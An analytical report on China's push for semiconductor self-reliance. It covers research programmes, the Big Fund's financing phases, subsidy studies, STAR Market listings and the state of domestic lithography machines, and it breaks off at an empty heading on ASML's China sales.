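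Officials call the general approach the "new-type whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The older version mobilised a planned economy to build China's atomic bomb and first satellite. The new one keeps central direction but also relies on companies, private investors and competition. Its best-known research programmes are the national science and technology major projects, each of which has a chief designer and one large goal, such as developing a heavy-duty gas turbine.

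Chokepoints compete with other priorities for this money. Jin (2025) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* that China's policy is also meant to preserve its existing leads and get ahead in new fields. The Hoover Institution counts eight emerging and nine future industries among the likely priorities, including brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

Nobody outside the system can say how much of China's research spending goes to chokepoint technologies. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) cites OECD data showing that China's public and private spending on research and development has caught up with America's, at more than $1 trillion a year, and is ahead after adjusting for purchasing power. The central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, 10% more than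 the year before, but neither total shows how much goes to lithography or memory.

Much of the missing information is secret. Beijing has never published its science and technology plan for 2021 to 2025 or its long-range plan to 2035, and some funding portals delete their records soon after posting them. The commission has no public website. By June 2025 officials had named only three of its members, including its chair, Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. In January 2025 the science ministry replaced the public names of most of its departments with numbers. The Strategic Planning Department, for example, became Department 1.

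The research firm Trivium China reported in March 2026 that the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) calls for a national list of critical and emerging technologies. This list would give planners an official counterpart to the newspaper's list, though outsiders may never see it.

### One project, from call to assessment

Provincial programmes are better documented. Jiangsu, a manufacturing province next to Shanghai, runs its own major projects in eight fields, including chips and AI. The Jiangsu Department of Science and Technology's *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026), a guide for applicants, divides each project into three to five joint tasks and assigns each task to a different organisation. The lead applicant must carry out one task itself, and its affiliated companies may not apply for the others, which should stop a single business group from collecting the whole grant. Projects usually take three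 years.

Jiangsu appoints some teams directly and chooses others by competition or through open calls (揭榜挂帅, roughly "take down the notice and take command"). In an open call, the funder publishes a problem and the performance it wants, and any qualified team may offer to solve it. Payment should then depend on results, not on the applicant's rank. Zhejiang's list for 2025, *2025年度“尖兵”“领雁”科技计划项目榜单*, sets a deadline of two or three years for each task, such as building a simulation engine for engineering design. For tasks marked with an asterisk, bidders must commit to every performance target.

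A medical project in Hunan's guide for 2026, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, is a good example because the province published both the problem and the test. China imports the core technology for devices that treat chronic pain by stimulating nerves. Anyone may apply to develop a substitute, though Hunan encourages companies and universities to work together. The team must collect clinical data, train an AI model on them and build a device that runs the resulting software. At the end, assessors look for:

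- a database on chronic pain;
- a model that predicts with at least 80% accuracy, and the software for it;
- one type of device;
- an application for at least one registration as a Class III (high-risk) medical device;
- at least one published invention patent.

These targets are sensible for a research project, but none of them covers sales, unit costs or how many devices still work after a year. A team could meet them all while hospitals remained as dependent on imports as before.

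Chip projects may well have stricter tests. Since 2018, the priorities have moved closer to what AI needs. For 2026, the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau plans to support new designs for AI chips, EDA software, interfaces for HBM4 (a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory) and light sources for EUV lithography.

### How many of the 35 China now makes

In the newsletter article *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, Amber Zhang (2025) claims that China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70% of these technologies. The Chinese article she translates more cautiously applies that figure to technologies with "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", which could mean either a promising prototype or a product that has replaced imports.

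The count is unreliable. The article credits China with domestic substitution in more than 21 areas, which is already 60% of 35. Adding the five areas it lists as partial breakthroughs brings the total to 26 or more, at least 74%. One of those five, aircraft engines, was not on the original list, which included only the housings around them. Lithography appears twice, once as a partial breakthrough and once, for EUV, as a field that foreigners still dominate. For most of the supposed successes, the article gives neither a market share nor a description.

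Even in this generous count, the clearest successes are outside chipmaking, in fields such as gas turbines, landing-gear steel and LiDAR. The article lists lithography, chip manufacturing and EDA software as only partial successes and polishing as still under foreign control, and it doesn't mention photoresists.

One possible reason for the difference is timing. In 2018 a Chinese expert told the newspaper that LiDAR was about to change from rotating mechanical sensors to solid-state ones, so Chinese companies could start level with foreign ones. Seven years later, Amber Zhang's article described two Chinese makers, Hesai and RoboSense, as globally competitive. Han (2025), in *Case study and enlightenment of key and core technology research*, builds a general model from such "windows of opportunity", in which the right point of attack depends on how mature the technology is, who wants it and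 how commercial the product is. Leading-edge lithography offers few such windows. The head of SMEE, China's main lithography company, recalled an ASML engineer telling him that the Chinese could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints.

Made in China 2025 has been audited better than the list of 35 technologies. This industrial plan from 2015 set targets for market share, local sourcing and technology in ten sectors. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that China had met or exceeded many of the targets and had usually made significant gains where it fell short. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, measures dependence on imports separately from dependence on foreign companies. An audit of chokepoints needs that distinction, because a foreign-owned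 factory in China reduces imports but may leave the know-how with an owner whom Washington can pressure.

### Where the ideas in Chinese patents come from

Chen and Esposito's preprint covers an earlier stage, the science that Chinese inventors draw on. Patent citations are a poor guide to it, because Chinese patents cite few foreign papers and older ones often cite none, so they compared texts instead. They searched the machine-translated titles and abstracts of 6.7 million invention patents produced in China for phrases from a dictionary of more than 27 million scientific terms. Then they looked for the same phrases in the titles and abstracts of papers published at least a year before the patent application. Shared phrases linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers.

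If a phrase occurs in *c* earlier papers, each of those papers gets a weight of 1/*c*. A paper's country is that of its last author's institution. Suppose 100 earlier papers contain "copper redox", 30 of them Chinese and 20 American. A patent with that phrase then adds 0.3 to China's total, 0.2 to America's and 0.5 to the totals of other countries.

In technologies that the US government treats as critical, including chips and AI, China's share rose from 2% in 2000 to 24% in 2025, while the US share fell from 31% to 18%. By 2025 China was ahead in semiconductors, while the United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing, biotechnology and quantum technology. The overall trend does not seem to result from translation or low-quality journals. For inventions with both a Chinese and an American filing, China's share was 23% using the translated Chinese text and 21% using the American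 text. When Chen and Esposito counted only highly cited journals, China still led across all fields, by 27% to 22%.

I would doubt such a measure for any country, mainly because it credits papers that the inventor may never have read and that may not have introduced the idea.

Chinese scientists now publish more papers than those of any other country, so China's share would tend to rise even if inventors' reading habits stayed the same.

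Chen and Esposito therefore also traced each phrase to the first paper that used it. In 2025 patents, 41% of the phrases that were more than ten years old at the time of the patent originated in the United States and 3% in China. Of the newer phrases, 46% originated in China and 12% in the United States. The older group is much larger, so Chinese laboratories mostly do science at scale with ideas from elsewhere, though they lead in the smaller set of recent ideas. The latest figures are the least certain, because the database of papers dates from January 2024 and the patents for 2025 are incomplete.

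The 24% and 18% shares leave more than half of the total for the rest of the world. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold several of the chokepoints in AI chips, so comparing only China and the United States misses much of the dependence. Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is losing its effect. That is plausible, but controls on chips and tools withhold finished goods, spare parts and servicing, so a Chinese engineer could know all the published science of EUV lithography and still lack an EUV machine.

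### From a prototype to volume production

A patent may describe something that no company ever makes. According to figures cited by the Hoover Institution, Chinese universities file far more patents than those of any other country, but fewer than 5% of their patents transfer to a user, compared with 54% in the United States.

A working prototype is better evidence, but in chipmaking it can still be very far from reliable mass production. Suppose a wafer goes through 500 steps, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, and one failure ruins the wafer. Any single step would look impressive in a demonstration, but only about 8% of wafers would survive all 500 (0.995^500). If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 61% would survive. Factories can repair some mistakes, but small differences in reliability still matter to them, and a prototype cannot reveal those differences.

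Sometimes the product works and customers still don't want it. The Asymmetric, a newsletter, gives the example of the tiny steel balls in ballpoint pen tips, which China imported. In 2011 the science ministry launched a project to make them in China. After five years and 60 million yuan of state funding, the steelmaker TISCO succeeded, and its shares rose by nearly 30%. But the new tips worked badly with the pen makers' Swiss machines and with Japanese and German ink, and the market was so small that steel mills had little reason to run a production line. Years later China reportedly still imported 80% of its ballpoints.

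Some officials are trying to fix this. In 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and its counterparts in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui invited makers and users of new products to work together in 45 areas. In their notice, they complained of innovations that firms cannot use, do not like using or do not know how to use. An industry body or a large customer is to lead each group and handle testing, standards and compatibility.

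Chipmakers also need funding while they learn to manufacture. In its work for the emergency project, Zhang Zhihe's group noted that foreign chipmakers financed research from their profits and that YMTC could not yet do so. In 2023 YMTC received $7 billion in state backing, nearly 50,000 times the likely cost of the emergency project.

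## The national chip investment fund

The central government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, in 2014 to buy shares in Chinese chip companies. It has raised money in three phases, and the third is slightly larger than the first two combined. About $1.9 billion of YMTC's $7 billion came from the Big Fund, and most of the rest came from investment companies in Hubei, YMTC's home province.

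### How the money reaches a factory

Phase III, registered on 24 May 2024, has 19 shareholders, all state-owned, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The Ministry of Finance is the largest, with 17.4% of the 344 billion yuan, and the investment arm of China Development Bank, which lends to support government policy, is second with 10.5% (TechNode, 2024). Six big state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). Shanghai's city government is also a shareholder through one of its companies.

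These are pledges, which the shareholders do not have to pay immediately. China Construction Bank has ten years to pay in its 21.5 billion yuan, according to Caixin. If every shareholder spreads its payments evenly over ten years, Phase III will receive less than $5 billion a year. By comparison, TSMC spent roughly $40 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

A management company, Sino IC Capital, has traditionally chosen the fund's investments. Phase III also invests through sub-funds. One of them, Guotou Jixin, started in December 2024 with 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Phase III, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025).

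The Big Fund buys shares instead of giving grants. Its stake depends on what the parties agree the company was worth before the deal:

stake = the fund's payment ÷ (value before the deal + all new money)

In September 2025 Piotech, which makes tools that deposit thin films on wafers, announced that its subsidiary Piotech Jianke would raise up to 1.04 billion yuan at a pre-deal valuation of 2.5 billion. Guotou Jixin agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan for a stake of about 12.7%. Piotech Jianke, which develops tools for stacking chips, had revenue of 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million, so it could hardly have paid the interest on a bank loan of that size.

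If Piotech Jianke fails, the state loses its money, as it would have with a grant. If the company does well, the fund can sell its shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes this recycling as a bigger advantage for China than the amount it spends. But recycling works only if gains on successful investments cover the losses on failed ones, and the Big Fund does not publish accounts that would show whether they do.

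The fund usually takes a minority stake, which leaves room for other investors. In 2025 Fortune Precision, a maker of parts for chipmaking tools, helped buy control of Compart, a Singapore-based maker of components that regulate gas flow in such tools. Fortune Precision put 600 million yuan into a holding company for the takeover, less than a fifth of the total funding. Its co-investors put in 1.57 billion, and a bank lent 1 billion. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports that Guotou Jixin, a Big Fund vehicle, became a shareholder of the holding company in July 2026, more than a year after the takeover. In this case the Big Fund followed other investors rather than attracting them.

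Many of the co-investors are state bodies too. In October 2026 new shareholders joined a company set up for the third phase of Hua Hong's chip factories in Wuxi. A Hua Hong company took 25%, an investment company from Wuxi 20%, a Phase III sub-fund 15% and a China Development Bank vehicle 14%, according to 东方财富网's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股华虹宏力旗下公司* (2026). Private money is easier to find in a 3.91 billion yuan fund that the memory maker CXMT set up with partners in 2026, but even there CXMT holds 30%, a Shanghai state fund 20% and a company linked to Alibaba only 10.2%, according to Avcioglu's *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race* (2026). CXMT itself grew with state capital, so some public money is now being invested in the industry for a second time.

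The Big Fund recovers its money mostly by gradually selling its shares in companies after they list on a stock exchange. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* lists several such sales in early 2026. The fund reduced its stake in Telink, a chip designer, from 6.93% to 5.97%, and planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, which expected to lose at least 230 million yuan for 2025. The newsletter, which relays Caixin's reporting, takes these sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies is ending. That seems premature because Phase III still has most of its 344 billion yuan to spend.

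A swap can also make a stake easier to sell. In December 2025 the fund exchanged its stake in SMIC North, which runs factories in Beijing, for shares in the listed parent, SMIC. Its holding of SMIC's Hong Kong shares rose from 4.79% to 9.25%, according to 聯合新聞網's *國家隊強力背書！ 大陸國家大基金持股中芯國際升至9.25%*.

### Three phases, from factories to chokepoints

| Phase | Start | Capital | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
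| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | chip factories; some design, packaging and memory |
| II | October 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | chip factories, memory, and more of the supply chain |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | tools and materials, packaging, AI chips; still some factories |

These dollar amounts come from Fortune (2024) and use exchange rates from about 2024. The yuan was stronger in 2014, so Phase I was worth closer to $23 billion when it began. Some sources list Phase I at only 98.7 billion yuan, which was its registered capital according to Chinascope. The larger figure is the total it raised.

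Phase I spent 60–70% of its money on chip manufacturing and only about 1% each on tools and materials, according to TrendForce. This left China with new factories full of foreign machines just before Washington restricted their sale. But the planners of 2014 could hardly have foreseen the restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers would have struggled without local factories to sell to. The fund also helped Chinese companies buy foreign ones while governments still allowed it. JCET, a packaging company, bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore and became one of the three largest in its field, as I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China* recounts.

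Phase II began a few months after Huawei joined the Entity List. It focused more on suppliers, but its largest single investment, $1.5 billion, still went to SMIC. It also invested in memory chipmakers, and holds about 8.7% of CXMT and 11.4% of YMTC. Phase I holds another 12% of YMTC. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) cites Chinese media for these figures.

The same article, which draws on the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, is the main source for the claim that the Big Fund has now turned from building factories to AI chips and packaging. It describes three tracks:

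- **Packaging and chip designs.** A sub-fund called Huaxin Dingxin paid 300 million yuan for 31.6% of a company that owns designs for processing images in cars. It also took 18% of a packaging company in Hefei.
- **Tools and materials.** This has been the most active track. It includes the investment in Piotech Jianke, whose tools can bond the layers of high-bandwidth memory.
- **AI chips.** The fund has backed several designers, including TsingMicro, which combines memory and arithmetic on one chip, and YunSilicon, which makes chips that connect processors to one another.

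Two years into Phase III, memory is not a track of its own and the fund supports it mainly through the bonding tools, so accounts that add it to this list are only partly right. When the phase began, analysts quoted by Chinascope thought it might favour high-bandwidth memory. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC may need the fund less now that they can turn to the stock market.

The turn away from factories is also doubtful once one compares the sums. When Phase III and other investors put $7.78 billion into SMIC South, SMIC's company for advanced chips, in December 2025, Phase I's stake there fell from 14.56% to 9.39%. The old shares therefore made up 64.5% of the enlarged company and the new ones 35.5%. Phase III ended up with 8.36%. If all the new investors paid the same price per share, its bill was

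(8.36 ÷ 35.5) × $7.78 billion ≈ $1.8 billion

This is nearly thirty times what Guotou Jixin promised Piotech Jianke. The Hua Hong investment supports the same conclusion. Huaxin Dingxin, supposedly the packaging sub-fund, took a 15% stake in Hua Hong's Wuxi company. That company has capital of $4.17 billion, so the stake would cost over $600 million if the shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings.

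Most of the deals that ijiwei describes involve suppliers and chip designers, so the fund has changed what it looks for. But the largest sums that outsiders can trace still go to factories. If memory is the tighter limit on accelerator production, as Goujon and colleagues expect, the money for SMIC South will add little AI computing power for now.

### Adding up the support

The fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan, or about $96 billion. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates public funding for China's whole chip effort since 2014 at $150 billion. Another common figure is about $142 billion for 2014 to 2023.

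These totals are similar but may cover different kinds of support. Phase III did not exist in 2023, so the Big Fund could account for at most $48 billion of the $142 billion, or a third. The other two thirds would have to be local funds, tax relief, loans and grants. CSIS does not break down its estimate, but if it includes all of Phase III, the Big Fund makes up nearly two thirds of it.

A second difficulty is separating subsidy from capital. If a state bank lends a chipmaker 100 million yuan at 3% when a commercial lender would have charged 5%, the subsidy is only 2 million yuan a year. When the state buys shares, the subsidy is the return it gives up compared with an ordinary investor. This method understates the help given to a startup that no private investor would fund, because the company would not exist without the state.

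The OECD's *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019) estimated that 21 large chip companies around the world received more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018, counting grants, tax relief and the estimated benefit of cheap loans and cheap equity. At SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, the support was worth roughly 30% of revenue or more. The data end before Phase II began, but the study shows why a company-by-company count can total much less than the funds' capital and still reveal very heavy support.

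Since 2020, companies that make chips at 28 nm or below and plan to operate for more than 15 years have been exempt from China's normal 25% corporate income tax for up to ten years, starting with their first profitable year. The exemption is generous, but it doesn't help factories while they are still losing money, which is when most of them need help.

Local funds are harder to add up. TrendForce reported that in July 2026 Shenzhen launched a 10 billion yuan fund for chips and related industries, and Wuhan launched one too. Shanghai's third chip fund has 6 billion yuan. Adding these funds to the Big Fund risks counting some money twice, because local governments are shareholders in the Big Fund, and national and local funds invest in one another's projects. An estimate can also be too low if it leaves out cheap land or a city's promise to buy back a factory building. I would therefore treat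 $150 billion as a rough guide to the scale of public finance, and certainly not as the amount given away.

### Successes and failures

SMIC's revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2014 to about $8 billion in 2024. YMTC was founded only in 2016, but by 2022 it was selling flash memory with more than 200 layers of cells, on par with the leading foreign makers.

CXMT was also founded in 2016 and makes DRAM, which serves as computers' working memory and is used to build high-bandwidth memory. According to City News Service, Hefei's state investment company began with just 10 million yuan and took shares in CXMT before it had products or customers. By the end of 2025, CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 7.67% of the market. Its revenue that year was 61.8 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體資本版圖再擴張 長鑫科技攜手多方設立私募股權基金*. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone was 50.8 billion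 yuan, more than eight times that of a year earlier. No memory maker can expand its factories that fast, so much of the increase must have come from higher prices. In the summer of 2026, CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange.

State capital was probably essential to YMTC and CXMT. Both spent years building factories before they had much to sell, and Samsung and its rivals could cut prices whenever a newcomer entered the market. The case is weaker for SMIC, which was already established in 2014, although it could hardly have grown as quickly without the money.

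None of this brought China near its overall goal under Made in China 2025, which was to raise the domestic share of chip supply to 70% by 2025. CSIS puts the actual share at about 30%.

The most notorious failure is Wuhan Hongxin, or HSMC. Founded in 2017, it planned to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for 14 nm and 7 nm chips, and hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, to run the company. Its majority shareholder had reportedly paid in none of the capital it had promised, and the local government carried much of the cost until the money ran out. The government took over the company, which never sold a chip, in late 2020 and told the staff to leave a few months later.

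The Big Fund had not invested in Wuhan Hongxin, so the case is better evidence about local governments than about the fund. A district that attracts a chip factory gets construction work, jobs and Beijing's attention. Its officials may have moved to other posts before anyone knows whether the factory works. Many places backed chip factories at the same time and competed for the same few experienced engineers. In 2020 the state magazine *Outlook Weekly* counted six large chip projects in five provinces that had stalled in just over a year. The national planning agency complained that companies with no experience, no technology and no skilled staff were rushing into the industry.

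Tsinghua Unigroup was much closer to the centre of the national plan. Tsinghua University owned 51% of the group, which was the main owner of YMTC and borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and build memory factories. In November 2020 it failed to repay a bond of 1.3 billion yuan. Its debts came to about 200 billion yuan. A creditor took it to court the following year, and in 2022 a consortium led by two investment firms took over the group in a 60 billion yuan deal. YMTC kept operating throughout. Unigroup wasted a great deal of money, but it also helped to build one of China's best chipmakers. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

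In July 2022, investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund, including Ding Wenwu, its general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president of Sino IC Capital. Both were still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to China Policy. A fund like this is vulnerable to corruption because a few managers decide which unlisted companies get money and at what price, and outsiders have no market price for comparison.

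Chip investors expected Phase III to be more cautious as a result. It did start slowly. Its first publicly disclosed investment, in Piotech Jianke, came almost sixteen months after registration. Caution might prevent another investment like Unigroup, but it could also lead managers to avoid young companies with uncertain technology, which are often the ones trying to replace a foreign monopoly.

### Whether subsidies made firms more productive

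Lists of successes and failures cannot show what would have happened without the money. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, examines this question using data on listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018. It compares the direct subsidies recorded in the companies' annual reports with their productivity, meaning how much they produce from a given amount of labour and capital. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies. Companies that received more also had slower productivity growth afterwards, even when the government had labelled the money as support for research.

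In a companion paper, *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Branstetter and Li found that companies in the sectors the plan favoured received more subsidies for innovation. But they found little statistical evidence that these companies became more productive, did more research, patented more or earned higher profits.

These studies give the best reasons to doubt that $150 billion buys $150 billion worth of progress. They are less informative about the Big Fund in particular, because they cover every industry, count direct subsidies rather than state shareholdings, and omit unlisted companies such as YMTC and CXMT. Measuring productivity early also makes chipmakers look very unproductive, since a new memory factory needs enormous capital for years before it produces much. Through 2018, for example, CXMT had costs but no sales.

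Productivity is only part of what Beijing wants. A Chinese tool that costs more and works less well than its American equivalent makes a factory less productive, but the factory can keep running if Washington stops exports. The subsidy works a bit like an insurance premium, and the studies do not measure the value of that protection.

### Chokepoint firms on the STAR Market

The STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, opened in 2019. It had 129 listed chip companies by the spring of 2026, according to the exchange's *New Core Arena, Hard-Tech Future* (2026). The board lets chip companies raise money from sources besides the state, and lets the Big Fund sell its shares in them.

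Morgan Stanley examined 229 STAR listings and found that companies working on chokepoint technologies made up about one in five in 2026, compared with less than one in ten in 2022 (Hale, 2026, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*).

Hale's article gives a figure of 21 firms for 2026, but it is unclear whether this counts only chokepoint firms or all STAR Market listings. If all 21 were chokepoint firms and made up a fifth of the listings, the STAR Market would have had about 105 new companies in 2026. An analyst quoted in MNI's *China Eyes More Tech IPOs, State Funds To Curb Volatility* expected only about 100 for the whole year across all the boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If 21 was the total number of STAR listings, one in five means about four companies, and one more or fewer would change the share by almost five percentage points.

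Even if the count were reliable, the rise would partly reflect decisions by the securities regulator, which controls how many companies list and which kinds qualify. In June 2026 it extended one of the STAR Market's listing standards to companies that develop large AI models and promised to support listings in other favoured fields, according to Xinhua's *Tech sector accounts for over 30 pct of A-share market cap* (2026). If fewer companies list and a larger proportion of them are chip suppliers, that could therefore be because the regulator turned other companies away.

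The count is reasonable evidence that chokepoint companies now make up a larger share of the board's listings. It does not show how much money they raised, whether their products work, or whether any factory has replaced a foreign supplier with them. It is also a late indicator. CXMT listed ten years after its founding, so some of the companies in the 2026 count must have begun work well before the October 2022 controls.

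## Lithography machines

Chinese chip factories have replaced many imported etching and cleaning tools with domestic ones, but they still print nearly all their finer patterns with foreign lithography machines. In 2024, ASML had 98.7% of the world market for immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, and Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers. Some of the most important suppliers are unavailable to rivals. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources.

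The parts also have to work together at full speed. *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* (Tom's Hardware) points out that a machine with perfect resolution is useless to a factory if it handles one wafer an hour. Of the more than a dozen companies that once made lithography machines, only ASML, Nikon and Canon survived as the machines became more complex. The two Japanese companies never brought an EUV machine to market, despite decades of experience in optics.

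### Wavelength and the smallest line

A formula from optics limits what a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air it cannot exceed 1, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask (the plate that carries the pattern), the angle of the light and the photoresist. For dense parallel lines it cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is a realistic working value:

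immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in immersion DUV machines, but EUV machines print lines only 3.5 times finer because their mirrors collect a narrower cone of light. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture to 0.55, which reduces the line width to about 7 nm.

These figures are the width of a line next to an equally wide gap. Measured this way, the finest wires on a typical 28 nm node are about 45 nm wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. The finest wires are about 20 nm wide on a 7 nm node and about 14 nm wide on a 5 nm node. Only EUV can print either of these in one exposure.

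### Printing a layer several times

A factory can still make 7 nm chips with immersion machines by splitting a dense pattern into several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, etches those lines, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the lines in between. The second set must align precisely with the first. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, a 4 nm error shrinks the gap on one side of each new line to 16 nm and widens the gap on the other side to 24 nm.

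Another version makes the extra lines without a second exposure. The factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls. It then removes the original lines, each of which leaves two thinner ones behind. Doing this twice turns one line into four and reduces the 43 nm calculated above to about 11 nm, fine enough for a 5 nm-class chip. But this produces only long, regular lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into circuits, and the cuts have to line up too.

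A country short of lithography machines loses output in two ways when it uses older ones, because the extra exposures take machine time and spoil some chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twelve dense layers need four exposures each instead of one, and that every extra exposure, with its etching and cleaning, spoils 1% of the chips. The 36 extra exposures would leave about 70% of the chips that would otherwise have worked (0.99^36). The twelve layers would also take four times as many machine-hours per wafer, so each working chip would need nearly six times as much machine time for those layers (4 ÷ 0.70).

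SMIC has reached 7 nm with multiple patterning. It has also tried to make 5 nm chips, apparently without a viable yield so far, according to AI Futures Project. The journal American Affairs says SMIC is under pressure to make Huawei's best designs by running ASML's machines past their design limits, often with low and uneven yields. By contrast, some memory makers with access to EUV machines are replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures, which are cheaper, according to ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as reported in bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

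### Shanghai Micro Electronics and the 02 project

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) began work in 2002 as the lead contractor for a 193 nm machine without immersion, under the 863 Program, a state technology programme. The effort fell well short of its goal. In 2008 the government tried again with the "02 project", which covered chipmaking equipment and processes and was the second of 16 major projects in its science plan for 2006 to 2020.

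Specialists worked on separate parts of the machine, and SMEE assembled them. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics worked on the projection lens, its sister institute in Shanghai on illumination, and Tsinghua University on the stage that moves the wafer. RSLaser, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, later took on the laser.

SMEE's sales were poor. A machine using an older, 248 nm laser brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. Its 90 nm machine, a prototype in 2011, has had negligible sales. The next model, the SSA800, was supposed to reach 28 nm using immersion lithography. Chinese media first expected it in 2021, then by the end of 2023. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder posted online that the machine existed, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry disclosed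 a contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number, which revived rumours about the SSA800, but it was apparently another 248 nm machine.

SMEE did much better with machines for packaging, where the patterns are coarser. In 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES, to concentrate on the harder machines. In November 2026 it displayed new models and claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines were domestic and that the machines were entering volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). That could be real progress, but the claim could describe a 248 nm machine as easily as an immersion machine, and SMEE's record is a reason to wait for a customer to confirm it.

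Lack of factory use probably held SMEE back more than lack of money. The 02 project also paid for etching tools, and Chinese factories adopted those. But they could buy lithography machines from ASML, and choosing SMEE's would have meant slower machines and lower yields. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had verified the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its factory. SMEE therefore never got the long runs of real wafers it needed to find the machines' faults.

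### Huawei and the first domestic immersion machines

Huawei had a stronger reason than most to take that risk because it lost access to TSMC in September 2020. It turned to building up Chinese toolmakers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei with money from the Shenzhen government, was founded in 2021, and its lithography affiliate Yuliangsheng reportedly in 2022.

By September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng. The machine was meant for 28 nm chips but could in principle reach 7 nm with multiple patterning, and most of its parts were Chinese (van Gerven, 2025, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*). According to heise online's *7 nanometers*, such a machine would replace ASML's machines but would not let China make finer structures than before.

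In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had begun mass production of immersion machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The maker, Shanghai Aishengna, is a state-owned company with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, no website, and the same address as Yuliangsheng. It has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so Beijing may have decided it could not support two separate immersion projects.

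The planned output is small for "mass production". The news outlet The Information, which broke the story, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, as James (2026) points out in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output. Reports differ on whether deliveries have begun. The Straits Times said they were planned for later in 2026, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already been delivered. Either way, the machines would still be in testing.

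Twenty machines could supply a substantial factory if they performed like ASML's. If each exposes 200 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each 7 nm wafer needs 60 immersion exposures (48 for the dense layers in the example above and 12 for simpler ones), one machine supports 20,000 wafers a year (200 × 6,000 ÷ 60) and 20 machines support about 33,000 a month. At a quarter of that productivity, the 20 machines support about 8,000 a month. When ASML's shares fell on the news, analysts at JP Morgan also questioned the machines' performance, asking about yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. There is almost no public evidence on those points.

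UBS analysts expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

### ASML's sales and servicing in China

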